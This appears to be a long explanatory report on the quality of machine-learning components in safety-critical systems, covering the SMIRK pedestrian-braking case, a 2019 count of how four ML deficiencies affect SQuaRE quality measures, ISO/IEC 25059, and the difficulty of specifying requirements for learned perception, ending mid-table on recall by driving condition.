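# Which factors most affect the quality of machine-learning components in safety-critical engineering

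## What is a machine-learning component, and what does it mean for a factor to matter most?

Machine learning is a way of making software in which an algorithm adjusts a model's internal numbers until the model's outputs fit a large collection of examples. Engineers use it for tasks where nobody can write adequate rules by hand, such as recognising a person in a camera image. A machine-learning component consists of a trained model and the processing of its inputs and outputs, and forms part of a larger system. *Quality Model for Machine Learning Components* (Lewis, Ozkaya and colleagues, 2026) defines it similarly: a data pipeline turns raw data into model inputs, the trained model produces an output, and an optional last step converts that output into the form other parts of the system need.

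A system is safety-critical when its failure can kill or seriously injure people. Its makers must show before release that it is acceptably safe. Learned components make this difficult in four recurring ways, and which does the most damage depends partly on how one defines damage.

### A pedestrian detector and what surrounds it

Automatic emergency braking for pedestrians is a convenient example because the chain from sensor to brake is short. Borg, Henriksson and colleagues built such a system, SMIRK, and published all of it, including the safety documents (*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*, 2022). SMIRK runs only in a driving simulator.

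A radar tracks objects ahead of the car. Ordinary code estimates the time to collision, assuming that the car and the object keep their present motion. When the estimate falls below four seconds, the code sends the latest camera image to the pedestrian detector. The detector is a neural network, a model made of many layers of simple numerical units, with about 7.5 million parameters (numbers set during training). It draws a box around anything it classes as a pedestrian and assigns a confidence score, and SMIRK keeps only detections that score above 0.448. A second network, the anomaly detector, then compresses the image and reconstructs it. A large reconstruction error means that the image differs from the training images, so SMIRK rejects it. A rule engine also applies common-sense checks, such as whether the pedestrian appears to be in mid-air. If the detection passes all these checks,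 the braking code applies the brakes at full power.

The machine-learning component here consists of the two networks and the code that coordinates and checks them. It does not include the radar, the braking code or the brakes. Where this boundary is drawn can affect whether a requirement is met. The limit was 0.1 false detections per hundred images within 80 metres. In the independent test before release, the detector alone exceeded it, with 0.21, but adding the anomaly detector reduced the figure to 0.015.

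At the level of the car, SMIRK can fail by missing a pedestrian or by braking for something that is not a pedestrian, which engineers call ghost braking. Borg and colleagues judged that missing a pedestrian is the more severe hazard, but that an attentive driver can still correct it by braking. Ghost braking can also kill, and the driver has almost no chance to counteract it.

### From requirement to verification

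Conventional safety engineering moves from requirements to design to verification. A requirement states what the system must do. SMIRK's top requirement is to brake if and only if a collision with a pedestrian is imminent. Engineers break this down into narrower requirements, such as missing at most 7% of pedestrians within 50 metres. In hand-written software, a designer then specifies modules and algorithms, programmers write the code, and a reviewer can trace each requirement to the lines that fulfil it. For verification, testers check the product against the requirements and measure how much of the code their tests have exercised.

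Training a model on data disrupts each of these steps. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer describe three problems from within the aircraft industry in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*. The intended behaviour comes from training examples instead of written "shall" statements. The parameters have no meaning that a person can read, so a requirement can't be traced to the part that fulfils it. The usual measure of test coverage becomes worthless, because every input exercises all the units of a neural network to some degree and a single test case can score 100%. *Ensuring the Trustworthy Development of AI Based Applications* (2025), from the German Aerospace Center, concludes that a certification framework driven by requirements is unsuitable for systems developed from data.

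Data largely take the place of the written chain. The algorithm sets the model's parameters using training data, and developers assess the finished model on separate examples, the test data. They use a third set, validation data, to tune choices such as the number of layers. Borg and colleagues kept the sets strictly apart. The simulator had eight human figures, and the team trained the detector on three of them, used two for internal tests and saved the last three, a businesswoman, a child and a male construction worker, for the final test of 208,884 images. Engineers from a company that had not helped develop the model ran that test.

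*Engineering problems in machine learning systems* (Kuwajima, Yasuoka and Nakae, 2019) points out that developers commonly collect one pool of data and split it into training and test sets. A good test score then shows that the model handles more data of the same kind, but developers still have to assume that the pool represents real driving conditions. The paper proposes using carefully specified test data as the requirements specification and carefully designed training data as the design specification. It presents this as a hypothesis about how the process should work, not as a description of current practice.

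Even a properly measured test score needs interpretation. SMIRK's testers counted a detection as false when the predicted box overlapped too little with the pedestrian's true outline, even though braking for that person would have been right. Engineers therefore include test results in an assurance argument (also called a safety case), a structured case, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. The argument for SMIRK follows a method from the University of York and rests on 34 documents and other artefacts, including the system requirements, the data, the training log and tests of the complete braking function.

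### Four deficiencies

Kuwajima and colleagues name four characteristics that distinguish machine-learning models from conventional components.

A component lacks a *requirements specification* when nobody has adequately stated what it must do and under which conditions. The conditions may only be implicit in the training data, as when developers train a model on daytime images without recording daytime as a condition. The desired behaviour may also be hard to define. No list of pedestrians is complete, for example, because they vary in age and in what they carry. SMIRK has far more written requirements than most research systems, but its desired behaviour is still not fully defined. One requirement obliges the component to recognise pedestrians whatever their appearance, yet the pedestrian figures available to train and test it included no girls and no female road workers.

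A component lacks a *design specification* when no document describes how it achieves its requirements in enough detail for someone to check the built component against it. Engineers can make training repeatable by recording the network structure, the training data, the settings and even the random seeds. Borg and colleagues published such a record, but it does not specify what any of the 7.5 million numbers that training produces should be.

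*Interpretability* is the degree to which people can understand how a component gets from input to output. Kuwajima and colleagues call neural networks black boxes in the sense that an engineer can observe every internal value and still not understand what is going on. An explanation is narrower than interpretability. It is information given to a person about why the component produced one particular output, such as a map of the image regions that most influenced a detection. A component can be interpretable without having a design specification. For example, anyone can read the rules of a small decision tree learned from data, although no designer specified them beforehand.

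*Robustness* is the ability to keep performing correctly when inputs are disturbed or unusual. EASA, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency, uses a broad definition in its guidance on machine learning, covering performance under all foreseeable conditions, and gives a narrower mathematical one for what it calls the stability of a model:

‖x′ − x‖ < δ ⇒ ‖f(x′) − f(x)‖ < ε

Here x is an input, x′ is a slightly altered copy, and f is the model. If the two inputs differ by less than δ, the two outputs must differ by less than ε. For a detector with a cut-off, even a small ε can be too large. SMIRK counts a confidence of 0.46 as a pedestrian but not 0.44, so a change of 0.02 can decide whether the car brakes. A stable model can also be wrong, since a model that misses the same pedestrian in both images can still satisfy the formula.

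### Noise, rare cases and violated preconditions

"Unusual input" covers three situations that call for different remedies, though the literature often treats them together. Kuwajima and colleagues, for example, place uncertain observation and rare cases under one heading, robustness. Telling the three apart requires the concept of an operational design domain, the declared set of conditions in which a system is supposed to work. SMIRK's domain is deliberately small: a rural single-lane road, clear weather with the sun overhead, clean sensors, a speed of at most 70 km/h, no other traffic, and at most one pedestrian.

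Observation noise changes the input but not the scene. For example, electronic error in a camera adds speckle to an image of a pedestrian without changing where she is standing. The correct answer stays the same, so noise is convenient to study. An engineer can take an image with a known answer, add a measured amount of noise and see whether the output changes.

A rare case is a real situation inside the operational design domain that occurs so seldom that ordinary data and testing may never contain it. EASA calls it an edge case when one parameter of the domain takes a rare value, and a corner case when at least two do so at once. In one of SMIRK's test scenarios, a businesswoman on the road 20 metres ahead runs straight at a car travelling at 16 metres per second. The scenario lies within the declared conditions, but few engineers would expect to find it in recorded traffic. The component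 detected her at the first possible moment and the car braked, but with only about one second to go it barely slowed before hitting her, so no improvement to the detector would have helped.

When a situation violates a precondition, the promise about the component's behaviour no longer applies. For example, once SMIRK's anomaly detector has rejected an object, SMIRK treats that object as an anomaly in all later images. Borg and colleagues justify this rule by the fact that the domain contains only one object at a time, so the justification fails if a traffic cone and a pedestrian are in view together. The component may still perform well in that case, but more testing inside the domain would not show whether it does.

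The boundaries depend on what the engineers have declared. Rain on the lens counts as noise for a braking system whose domain includes rain, and as a violated precondition for SMIRK, whose domain requires clear weather. EASA calls an input a *novelty* if it fits the declared domain only because the engineers forgot a parameter. SMIRK's requirements cover only upright pedestrians. If the team had not written down that restriction, a person lying on the road would be a novelty.

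The term "out of distribution" can also cause confusion. EASA applies it to data drawn from a different distribution than the training data, so an input can be out of distribution and still belong to the declared domain. SMIRK's anomaly detector rejected every geometric shape in the final test, as intended. It also rejected 2,762 images of pedestrians that the main detector had found, and 2,546 of these showed the construction worker, a figure who belongs to the domain but was absent from the training data. The anomaly detector lowered the false-detection rate, but within 50 metres it raised the share of missed pedestrians from 0.18% to 3.2%, which is still below the 7% limit.

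### Four senses of "matters most"

Someone who asks which deficiency matters most may have any of four questions in mind, and each has its own kind of evidence.

In one sense, a factor matters when it makes many quality measure elements unusable. These elements are the basic counts behind each measure in a quality model, a standard list of the characteristics by which engineers specify and measure a product's quality. For example, functional correctness is X = 1 − A/B, where A is the number of incorrect functions and B is the number of functions considered. If nobody can decide whether detecting a person with an umbrella is a separate function from detecting a person without one, neither B nor X has a definite value. The DENSO study counted the elements made unusable in this way. Its result concerns what engineers can demonstrate with their existing tools, and a component could be safe even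 if its quality measures are undefined.

A more direct test is how often a factor contributes to accidents that cause deaths, injuries or recalls. This test cannot be applied to SMIRK, which has only been run in simulation. For systems on the road, it is hard to attribute an accident to a particular factor. Investigators can establish that a detector failed to recognise a person at night, but whether the root cause was poor robustness or a requirement that did not mention darkness often depends on how they describe the failure. Some deficiencies also leave less evidence than others. For example, a vehicle's data recorder does not show that a design document was missing.

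Engineers' ratings are a third kind of evidence. Lewis and colleagues surveyed 22 practitioners in August and September 2025 and asked them to score quality attributes for both importance and difficulty of testing. Borg and colleagues did something similar on a small scale, giving each of ten quality characteristics a low, medium or high priority for SMIRK. Ratings draw on experience that accident databases don't hold, including problems that engineers caught before release. They also depend on who answers, and more than half of the survey's respondents were unfamiliar with quality attributes as a concept or had only read about them.

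Finally, a factor can matter because a product cannot reach the market until its maker has dealt with it. Aviation has the most explicit demands, though they are still changing. EASA published the second issue of its guidance in March 2024 and put a proposed third issue out for consultation in 2026. It proposed its first regulations on AI in November 2025. According to AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, public comments closed in March 2026, and the proposal was still awaiting the agency's responses in September. The United States Federal Aviation Administration instead decides project by project what evidence it needs, as Bezzecchi and colleagues describe. A regulator's demands show where an applicant must produce evidence. The regulator may require that evidence because the danger there is great, or because the older methods of producing evidence no longer work.

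## Which factors did the 2019 count find most damaging, and how solid is it?

The DENSO study checked how much of an established software quality standard engineers can still apply when the software contains a learned model. The standard, SQuaRE (Systems and software Quality Requirements and Evaluation), is published as the ISO/IEC 25000 series. Each of its quality models branches into characteristics, then sub-characteristics, then measures, and finally quality measure elements. For example, one branch runs from product quality through reliability and maturity to mean time between failures, whose elements are operation time and the number of failures.

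Kuwajima and colleagues checked SQuaRE element by element to be as precise as possible. SQuaRE had 179 elements for product quality, 126 for data quality and 61 for quality in use, which concerns how well the running system serves its users. The team left out a fourth model, for IT services, because it had no elements. For each of the 366 elements and each of the four deficiencies, they asked whether engineers could still measure the element as they do in a conventional system. They judged 20 of the 1,464 combinations affected.

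### Where the twenty effects fall

Missing requirements account for eight of the twenty, weak robustness for seven, poor interpretability for three and a missing design specification for two. Kuwajima and colleagues conclude that missing requirements and weak robustness have the greatest impact on conventional quality models. They do not rank one above the other, nor do they in the abstract of their 2020 journal version.

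| Deficiency and reason | Elements affected | Product quality | Data quality | Quality in use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requirements: unstated preconditions | Functions tested in different operating environments; data items with a definable required range; distinct contexts of use required; additional contexts of use | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Requirements: functions lacking detail | Incorrect functions; functions missing or incorrect for a usage objective; functions that give similar results as before; outlying data values | 3 | 1 | 0 |
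| Robustness: uncertain observation | Incorrect functions; functions missing or incorrect for a usage objective; serious failures avoided in tests | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Robustness: rare cases | Failures that occurred; failures detected during observation; test functions required; outlying data values | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Interpretability | Components with no impact on others; functions with state monitoring; diagnostic functions useful for causal analysis | 3 | 0 | 0 |
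| Design specification | Redundant components; expected time for a modification | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | | 15 | 3 | 2 |

Missing requirements do damage for two reasons. First, without stated preconditions, engineers cannot count the functions tested in different operating environments, because nobody has decided which environments differ. If the training images are the only record of the conditions, nobody can say whether dusk on a rural road is a new environment or part of an old one. Second, the functions are not defined in enough detail, so engineers have no documented basis for deciding how many functions to count for the different kinds of pedestrians.

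Weak robustness also takes two forms. Under uncertain observation, a slight change in the input can reverse the output, so the number of correct results differs from one trial to the next. Rare cases can distort the mean time between failures, which is the operation time divided by the number of failures. If a difficult situation never comes up during the test, the failure count is too low and the mean time too long. This error is harder to notice, because a reviewer who sees only the final figure has no reason to distrust it.

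The remaining five effects mostly concern maintenance and backup. Developers can't predict how long a model will take to retrain, so they can't estimate how long a modification will take. They also don't know a trained model's strengths and weaknesses. Two detectors in one car may therefore share a blind spot, in which case the second adds nothing, even though an inspector would count it as a backup. Kuwajima and colleagues listed the monitoring and diagnostic functions because they saw no established way to monitor or diagnose a learned model.

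The team found no effect on most of the standard, including the 29 elements for performance efficiency, such as response time, and the 22 for security.

### One measure worked through

The two leading factors both undermine the formula for functional correctness, X = 1 − A/B, where A is the number of incorrect functions and B is the number of listed functions. The formula works well for conventional software. For example, if a parking aid has 20 listed functions and testers find one of them incorrect, X is 0.95.

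A pedestrian detector might miss everyone who carries an umbrella at night and find everyone else. If one team treats "detect pedestrians" as a single function, that function is incorrect, so A and B are both 1 and X is 0. A second team distinguishes three age groups and three things to carry (nothing, a bag, an umbrella), which makes nine functions. The three umbrella functions fail, so X is 0.67. A third team also separates day from night, which makes 18 functions. Three still fail, so X rises to 0.83. The same detector gets three different scores because B depends on a specification that nobody has written.

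Even if everyone agrees on the 18 functions, weak robustness can change A, the number of incorrect functions. Suppose the testers run the detector once and find three incorrect functions. They repeat the run on images with a little added noise, and two more detections fall below the cut-off. A rises to 5 and X drops from 0.83 to 0.72, although the detector is unchanged.

Kuwajima and colleagues find the same pattern in other ratios. The numerator, A, counts correct or incorrect behaviour, and weak robustness makes that count uncertain. The denominator, B, counts preconditions or functions, which missing requirements leave undefined. Repeated trials on disturbed inputs can show how much A varies, as the authors note, but they can't establish B, because B depends on a decision about what the component is for.

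### How far the ranking depends on the counting

Miroslaw Staron, a professor of software engineering, praised the analysis on his blog (Staron, in *Problems with engineering AI systems*), but he did not repeat the analysis himself. The count rests on the judgement of its three authors, who describe no independent second rating.

Lewis and colleagues did a comparable exercise when they built their own quality model. Four of them independently sorted 80 groups of quality attributes by whether engineers can test them on the machine-learning component, on the whole system, or on both. Their initial agreement, measured by Fleiss' kappa, was 0.539, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. They called this moderate and settled their differences by discussion. If the DENSO judgements were about as uncertain, the difference between eight items and seven would carry no information.

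The 2019 text also contradicts itself about two effects, which changes the tally. In its itemised list, requirements affect functional correctness through the number of *incorrect* functions (A), but in the running text and the notes to the example table, they affect it through the number of functions *considered* (B). The same mismatch occurs for functional appropriateness, the next measure. The notes are probably right, since they fit the argument. In that case, only one element, the number of outlying data values, is harmed by both leading factors, and the 20 effects involve 19 different elements. If the list is right, three elements appear twice, and the effects involve only 17.

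A smaller discrepancy is that the product-quality subtotals add up to 17, but the stated total is 15. The rows for modularity and replaceability each give a count of two affected elements but name only one. The authors also attribute three effects (on redundancy, coupling and modification time) to missing design specifications and poor interpretability together, but their tables assign each effect to only one of these factors. By contrast, the tables count the outliers under both requirements and robustness.

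The same tables therefore support several tallies:

| Way of counting | Requirements | Robustness | Interpretability | Design specification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Items as listed | 8 | 7 | 3 | 2 |
| Following the product-quality subtotals | 9 | 7 | 4 | 2 |
| Counting joint causes under both factors | 8 | 7 | 5 | 3 |
| Leaving out the three elements listed under both leading factors | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 |
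| Product quality only | 4 | 6 | 3 | 2 |

Requirements and robustness always rank in the top two, but they swap places when only product quality is considered. Interpretability is sometimes within one item of them, and design specification always ranks last.

The grouping matters even more than the slips, because each leading factor combines two problems that call for different remedies. Counted separately, unstated preconditions, functions lacking detail and rare cases have four effects each, uncertain observation and poor interpretability have three each, and a missing design specification has two, so most of the original gap disappears. An engineer who treats uncertain observation and rare cases as separate problems has no strong reason, on this evidence, to put uncertain observation ahead of poor interpretability.

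Kuwajima returned to the question the same year. In *Adapting SQuaRE for Quality Assessment of Artificial Intelligence Systems*, Kuwajima and Ishikawa (2019) again went through the elements for product quality and quality in use, and gave eight examples of elements that stop working when a component learns one large, fuzzy function from data. Six of the eight are not among the original twenty. These include the number of functions specified, which the first analysis had left unmarked, and the number of tasks completed.

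The follow-up also identifies problems with other measures. Cyclomatic complexity is a standard measure that counts the independent paths through a program. A neural network has only one, so the score is always the same and is useless for assessing the network. The measure of protection against data corruption does not cover adversarial examples, which are inputs with changes that are too small for people to notice but make a model go wrong. The original count had found no effect on anything under security, the category that includes this measure.

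The follow-up makes the individual numbers look less reliable but the broad conclusion somewhat stronger. Kuwajima and Ishikawa trace the failure of the counting measures to the lack of a specification and to unstable behaviour, so the additional elements would mostly widen the lead of requirements and robustness. They say nobody has yet established a good measuring technique for several other failures, including those in monitoring, modularity and modification time. The two papers share a lead author, so their agreement is not independent confirmation.

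### Unmeasurable and harmful are different things

The count gives every element the same weight. The number of failures that occurred, redundancy, and the number of functions that give similar results after a replacement each count for one. The last of these matters to a buyer who is changing suppliers but seldom affects a pedestrian's safety. Problems with redundancy can be more dangerous, because two detectors with the same blind spot may both fail in the situation for which a carmaker installed the second.

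The number of elements SQuaRE lists under each heading reflects its developers' interests. Usability had 43 elements and functional suitability only eight. A deficiency that disrupted menus and help texts could therefore have scored higher than one that made it impossible to tell whether the brakes respond to people.

SQuaRE also took shape before learned components were common in industry, which probably lowered the score for interpretability. The standard was written on the assumption that programmers could read the software, so it had few elements that poor interpretability could damage. It didn't cover training data either. Its data-quality model covers data that the product holds, such as a database of customers' addresses, so wrong labels in a detector's training images would not count against any element in the standard.

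The standard's characteristic closest to physical harm is freedom from risk, which includes risks to health and safety. Kuwajima and colleagues found that no deficiency affected any of its 21 elements. This does not rule out new health risks from learned components, because an engineer can still count injuries in the usual way, whatever caused them. The 2019 count is therefore little help in determining which deficiency injures people.

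### The repairs that the study proposed

Kuwajima and colleagues suggested new measures for the gaps they had found, and left most of the work to future research. Engineers should write as detailed a specification as they can and cover the rest with examples. Quality models would then need to assess the specification itself, which SQuaRE had treated as given.

The proposed measure for the written part is the number of functions whose preconditions engineers have specified with a structured argument, divided by the number that could benefit from such a specification. A similar ratio covers detailed descriptions of the functions. The argument could be a diagram in goal structuring notation, which splits a main claim into smaller claims until each branch ends in evidence. The measure for the examples is the share of these end points that have matching sample data.

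These ratios would expose some gaps. The SMIRK team's pedestrian figures included no girls. If the team's argument had contained a branch for girls, that branch would have had no sample data, and the score would have shown the gap. Without that branch, the score could still have been perfect, because the measure checks the data against the argument but doesn't check whether the argument covers what occurs on the road. The denominators also remain hard to determine, since "functions that could benefit" from a specification are no easier to count than functions considered.

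The proposal for uncertain observation is to add the number of trials and the variance to each measure, so that a detector would get an average score with a spread. This is the most practical of the proposals because it needs no new theory and deals directly with the fluctuation in A.

Rare cases are harder because nobody can list all of them in advance. The authors suggest measuring the search for them instead, by the effort put into it and the number of rare cases found per unit of time. The second figure is ambiguous, since a falling discovery rate may mean that few cases remain or that the searchers keep looking in the same places.

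They also want separate quality measures for development data. They treat test data as part of the requirements, so its quality score would fall with any gap between the written specification and the samples collected. The measure for training data would include the accuracy of manual labels, which developers would have to balance against the cost of labelling.

Kuwajima and Ishikawa turned some of this into instructions for using SQuaRE. Evaluators should split a large learned function into smaller ones by dividing the data, for example by pedestrian type and weather, and then assess each part. Experts in the application have to choose the divisions. In the umbrella example, they would decide whether B is 1, 9 or 18. Once they have decided and recorded their reasons, two laboratories can at least calculate the same X.

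### What the standards have added since

ISO and IEC published ISO/IEC 25059, a quality model for AI systems, in June 2023. CEN, the European Committee for Standardization, adopted it unchanged in August 2024, according to the European edition of ISO/IEC's *Quality model for AI systems* (2024). The drafting committee agreed that the SQuaRE series needed more than reinterpretation. The introduction to an earlier draft, ISO/IEC's *Quality model for AI systems* (2022), cites a technical report which found that the series does not sufficiently address the data-driven, unpredictable nature of AI systems.

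The 2023 edition adds five sub-characteristics to product quality: *robustness* (under reliability), *transparency* (under usability), *user controllability*, *functional adaptability* and *intervenability* (an operator's ability to step in and prevent harm). It also adds transparency and the mitigation of societal and ethical risks to quality in use. Several of these additions, including controllability and new kinds of risk to people, resemble ones that Kuwajima and Ishikawa had proposed based on the European Commission's ethics guidelines.

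Two of the four deficiencies thus have a counterpart in the standard, though the match is loose. The 2022 draft defines robustness as maintaining performance "under any circumstances", and its examples range from adversarial inputs to harsh environments. Nobody could test for that fully, because the definition doesn't limit the conditions. EASA's definition does, by referring to foreseeable conditions. Transparency in the draft means communicating appropriate information about the system, such as its training data and performance benchmarks, to the people concerned. A thoroughly documented detector could therefore score well on transparency even if nobody understood how its network reaches its outputs.

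The 2022 draft quality model has no entries for missing requirements or missing design specifications. This does not show that the committee thought them unimportant, because a quality model lists properties of a product, and a missing document is not a property of the product. In a note added to the entry for functional correctness, the committee warns that machine-learning methods do not usually give correct results in all observed circumstances, and advises engineers to measure correctness and incorrectness carefully. The draft leaves the measurement formulas to other documents.

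Lewis and colleagues object that ISO/IEC 25059 mixes system properties with component properties. For example, a model developer alone cannot test co-existence, the ability to share an environment with other products without harming them. The objection also applies to the 2019 count, which compared deficiencies of models with a standard written for systems. Makers can add monitoring around a network that nobody understands, as Borg and colleagues did with SMIRK's anomaly detector, so it may still be possible to count the functions with state monitoring.

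According to the draft second edition of ISO/IEC 25059 in CEN's *Quality models for AI systems* (2025), the main changes are alignment with newer versions of the general quality models, a separate model for AI services, and a new sub-characteristic for environmental sustainability. None of these closes the gaps that ranked highest in the 2019 count. Voting on the draft ended in March 2026. ISO's *Quality models for AI systems* lists the project at that stage, while arc42's *ISO/IEC 25059*, a reference page for software architects, mentions a final draft.

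The more relevant change is in the standard that contains the formulas. A draft revision from January 2026, ISO/IEC's *Measurement of product quality* (2026), has a section of measures for safety. Kuwajima and colleagues could not include safety because the general product model did not have that characteristic until 2023. Anyone who repeated their count today would start from a different list of elements.

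The draft keeps X = 1 − A/B for functional correctness and adds a measure called functional accuracy, in which A is the number of test cases that miss a set threshold and B is the number of test cases for one specific function. In the committee's example, an object-recognition function that misclassifies 10 of 100 images has an accuracy of 0.9. B is now a count of images, so it depends on which images the team selects rather than on how finely the team divides up pedestrians. If two of the 100 images show someone with an umbrella at night, the imaginary detector from the earlier example misses both and still scores 0.98. The committee warns that the values depend on how adequate the test cases are and how well they cover normal and exceptional conditions, which someone must describe first.

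## Why is it hard to specify requirements and preconditions for a learned component?

Describing those conditions is part of requirements engineering, the discipline of working out and writing down what a system must achieve. The field has a well-known account of what a complete specification must do, but learned components do not fit it.

### What a specification has to guarantee

Zave recounts on her website that she and Michael Jackson felt unable to write meaningful specifications until they had settled what requirements are. Their answer, *Four dark corners of requirements engineering* (1997), separates statements about the world from statements about the machine. A requirement, R, states what people want to be true in the world, for example that the car does not hit pedestrians. Domain assumptions, D, state what is true of the world whatever the machine does, for example that the road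 offers grip. The specification, S, states what the machine must do, for example that it applies the brakes when a person is less than four seconds away. Bennaceur, Rajbahadur and colleagues (2026), in *From Failure to Alignment*, write the relation between them as

D, S ⊨ R

The symbol ⊨ means that R must be true whenever everything on its left is true. *The meaning of requirements* (Jackson, 1997) gives a practical test for S: a programmer should be able to build the machine from S without knowing anything more about the surroundings.

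Suppose a car travelling at 16 metres per second starts braking 64 metres from a person standing in the road. On a dry road, full braking might slow the car by 8 metres per second every second, so it stops after 16 metres. On ice, braking might slow it by only 1.5 metres per second every second, and it would need 85 metres to stop. The software satisfies S both times, but on ice R fails because the assumption about grip is false. In a conventional project, someone has written that assumption down, so a reviewer can ask about ice.

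A learned pedestrian detector has neither a complete specification (S) nor a complete set of domain assumptions (D). "Detect pedestrians" fails Jackson's test because nobody could build a detector from those words without knowing what pedestrians look like. Developers supply that knowledge as images, and any regularity in the images can act as an assumption. If everyone pictured is upright, the detector may work only for upright people, even though no document mentions posture. Bennaceur and colleagues observe that failures often arise because such assumptions are vague, violated or out of date, as well as from flawed implementation.

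Early in the Covid-19 pandemic, some developers trained models to recognise the disease in chest scans, with a widely used set of children's scans as the comparison group. The models learned to distinguish adults from children. If anyone had written out the assumptions D, the list would have included the claim that the two groups of scans differed only in the disease, and a radiologist could have rejected that claim at once.

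### Why "pedestrian" has no complete definition

Writing S properly starts with defining the thing to detect, but a definition can cover too few cases or too many. *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021) quotes a dictionary that defines a pedestrian as a person going on foot, which excludes wheelchair users. Replacing "pedestrian" with "person" includes them, but it also includes a passenger in a parked car.

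Salay and Czarnecki (2018), in *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software*, explain why better wording does not solve the problem. A complete definition of a pedestrian needs conditions that are both sufficient (everything that meets them is a pedestrian) and necessary (every pedestrian meets them). A nearly sufficient condition is having two legs, two arms, a torso and a head, suitably connected, in a standing posture. It leaves out someone who has one arm or whose head is hidden behind a sign. A nearly necessary condition is being less than 8 feet tall, but dogs and litter bins also meet it. Such conditions only partly define a pedestrian, and people rely on examples for the rest. A mannequin meets even the nearly sufficient condition, so Salay and Czarnecki suggest adding context, such as a rule that pedestrians do not stand in shop windows.

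The rules also have a grounding problem because they define "pedestrian" by "leg", "arm" and "torso". A program that receives only pixels needs definitions of those words too, and each is as hard to define as "pedestrian".

As *An Analysis of ISO 26262* (2017) notes, an engineer can state a top-level requirement such as "identify the pedestrians that the vehicle must not harm" completely enough to trace it to a hazard. It is harder to turn that requirement into something a tester can check image by image, and many industrial teams stop before that point. One engineer interviewed for *Requirements Engineering for Automotive Perception Systems* (2023) thought it hardly possible to specify all functions of a self-driving car precisely, and said that teams use high-level measures of safety, performance or comfort instead. The problem extends beyond cars. Umm-e-Habiba, Haug and colleagues (2024)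 reviewed 126 studies in *How Mature is Requirements Engineering for AI-based Systems?* and found that requirements specification was among the most prevalent challenges, together with explainability and the gap between machine-learning engineers and end users.

Salay and Czarnecki also estimated how many of the verification and testing methods in ISO 26262, the main standard for functional safety in cars, engineers could still apply when a component lacks a specification or a readable model. They weighted each method by how strongly the standard recommends it. Without a specification, but with a model that people can read, 50% of the verification methods and 52% of the testing methods remain. With a specification but an unreadable model, 97% of the testing methods remain, but only 26% of the verification methods do, because many verification methods require someone to read the code. This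 agrees only partly with the DENSO ranking, since missing requirements limit testing far more than poor interpretability does, but poor interpretability limits verification more. Like the DENSO count, these figures measure which established methods still work, not how many people a deficiency injures.

### If engineers could specify it, why would they train it?

One objection to specifying requirements for a learned component is that engineers use machine learning because they cannot specify the task clearly, as Hu, Salay and colleagues (2022) acknowledge in *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System*. If engineers could write a full specification, they could apparently program the component instead of training it.

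Salay and Czarnecki largely accept this and turn it into a rule. Before training begins, a team should ask whether it can specify the safety requirement completely. If it can, it should program the component rather than train it. Sometimes a stricter requirement is easier to specify. "Detect all pedestrians within 10 metres" has no complete definition, but "detect all obstacles within 10 metres" does, and conventional processing of radar or laser signals can meet it. Since every pedestrian is an obstacle, the stricter requirement covers the original one. However, a car that brakes for every obstacle also brakes for a drifting plastic bag, and a car that can avoid only one of two obstacles must distinguish a person from an object.

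Contrary to the objection, a task that can be specified exactly may also be impractical to program directly. The rules of chess define exactly which moves win, but nobody can write down a practical procedure that always finds them, and the strongest programs use learned components. Engineers may therefore have an exact requirement to check a component against even when that requirement doesn't help them build it.

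For perception, the more useful reply is that a specification can be partial and still rule out dangerous behaviour. Salay and Czarnecki write a partial specification as a precondition and a postcondition:

for every input I: if I satisfies *pre*, then I and the output F(I) together satisfy *post*

A complete specification allows exactly one output for each permitted input, whereas a partial one may allow several. For example, a partial specification might require that moving a pedestrian slightly to the right in an image does not change the component's output, or F(g(I)) = F(I), where F is the component, I is the image and g is the shift. This requirement covers an unlimited number of images without defining a pedestrian. Engineers can use it to generate training data, choose a suitable type of network, steer training, check the finished model and detect faults while the car is driving.

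A useless component can easily satisfy a partial specification. For example, a detector that never reports a pedestrian passes the shifting test. Partial specifications therefore need to be paired with requirements for how often the component must be right, and under which conditions.

### Declaring the domain

Declaring an operational design domain documents assumptions that would otherwise be implicit in the training data. Kuwajima and colleagues divide the domain's attributes into static ones, such as weather, time of day and road type, and dynamic ones, such as the motion of the car and of other road users. They found no standard method for listing these attributes and note that the varieties of roads, traffic lights and road users are uncountable.

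Borg and colleagues had an easier task with SMIRK because they took the kinds of pedestrian in the domain from the simulator's object catalogue. A team working on real roads would have needed long-term traffic observations and accident statistics. Borg and colleagues then traced the safety requirements for the learned component to requirements on the data, which they grouped under relevance, completeness, balance and accuracy.

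Declaring a domain makes D, S ⊨ R easier to defend because it strengthens the assumptions in D, but the car may still encounter conditions outside that domain. If the declared domain excludes fog, a person or another system has to keep the car from relying on the detector in fog. Engineers can also leave out ordinary situations. For example, the Uber test software involved in the fatal 2018 crash in Tempe, Arizona, was not designed to allow for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk.

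### Test data with stated proportions

A domain description lists conditions but does not specify how well the component must perform in each. Kuwajima and colleagues propose including these requirements in the specification of the test data. In their example, 40% of the test data come from fine days, 30% from fine nights, 20% from rainy days and 10% from rainy nights. Each condition has its own required performance. The model must recognise 90% of pedestrians and 80% of vehicles by day, and 85% of each by night.

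The sources disagree about whether data can serve as a specification. Salay and Czarnecki argue that training data cannot, because a finite set of examples is bound to be incomplete and may not be representative, whereas a specification also covers cases that nobody has collected. *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* says the data set must count as part of the specification and meet the same standards of correctness, completeness and consistency. The two positions are compatible if the specification contains more than the data. For example, it could add a written rule for drawing images from a described population and a required score, which would extend the requirements beyond the collected images to ones that nobody has taken yet.

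A simple calculation shows why the score has to apply to each condition separately. Recall is the share of the pedestrians actually present that a detector finds. Suppose an imaginary detector has the recall shown below, and the conditions on the road later differ from those in the test:

| Condition | Recall | Share in test | Contribution | Share on the road | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
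| Fine day | 99% | 40% | 39.6 | 10% | 9.9 |
| Fine night | 98% | 30% | 29.4 | 30% | 29.4 |
| Rainy day | 97% | 20% | 19.4 | 20% | 19.4 |
| Rainy night | 80% | 10% | 8.0 | 40% | 32.0 |
| Average recall | | | 96.4% | | 90.7% |

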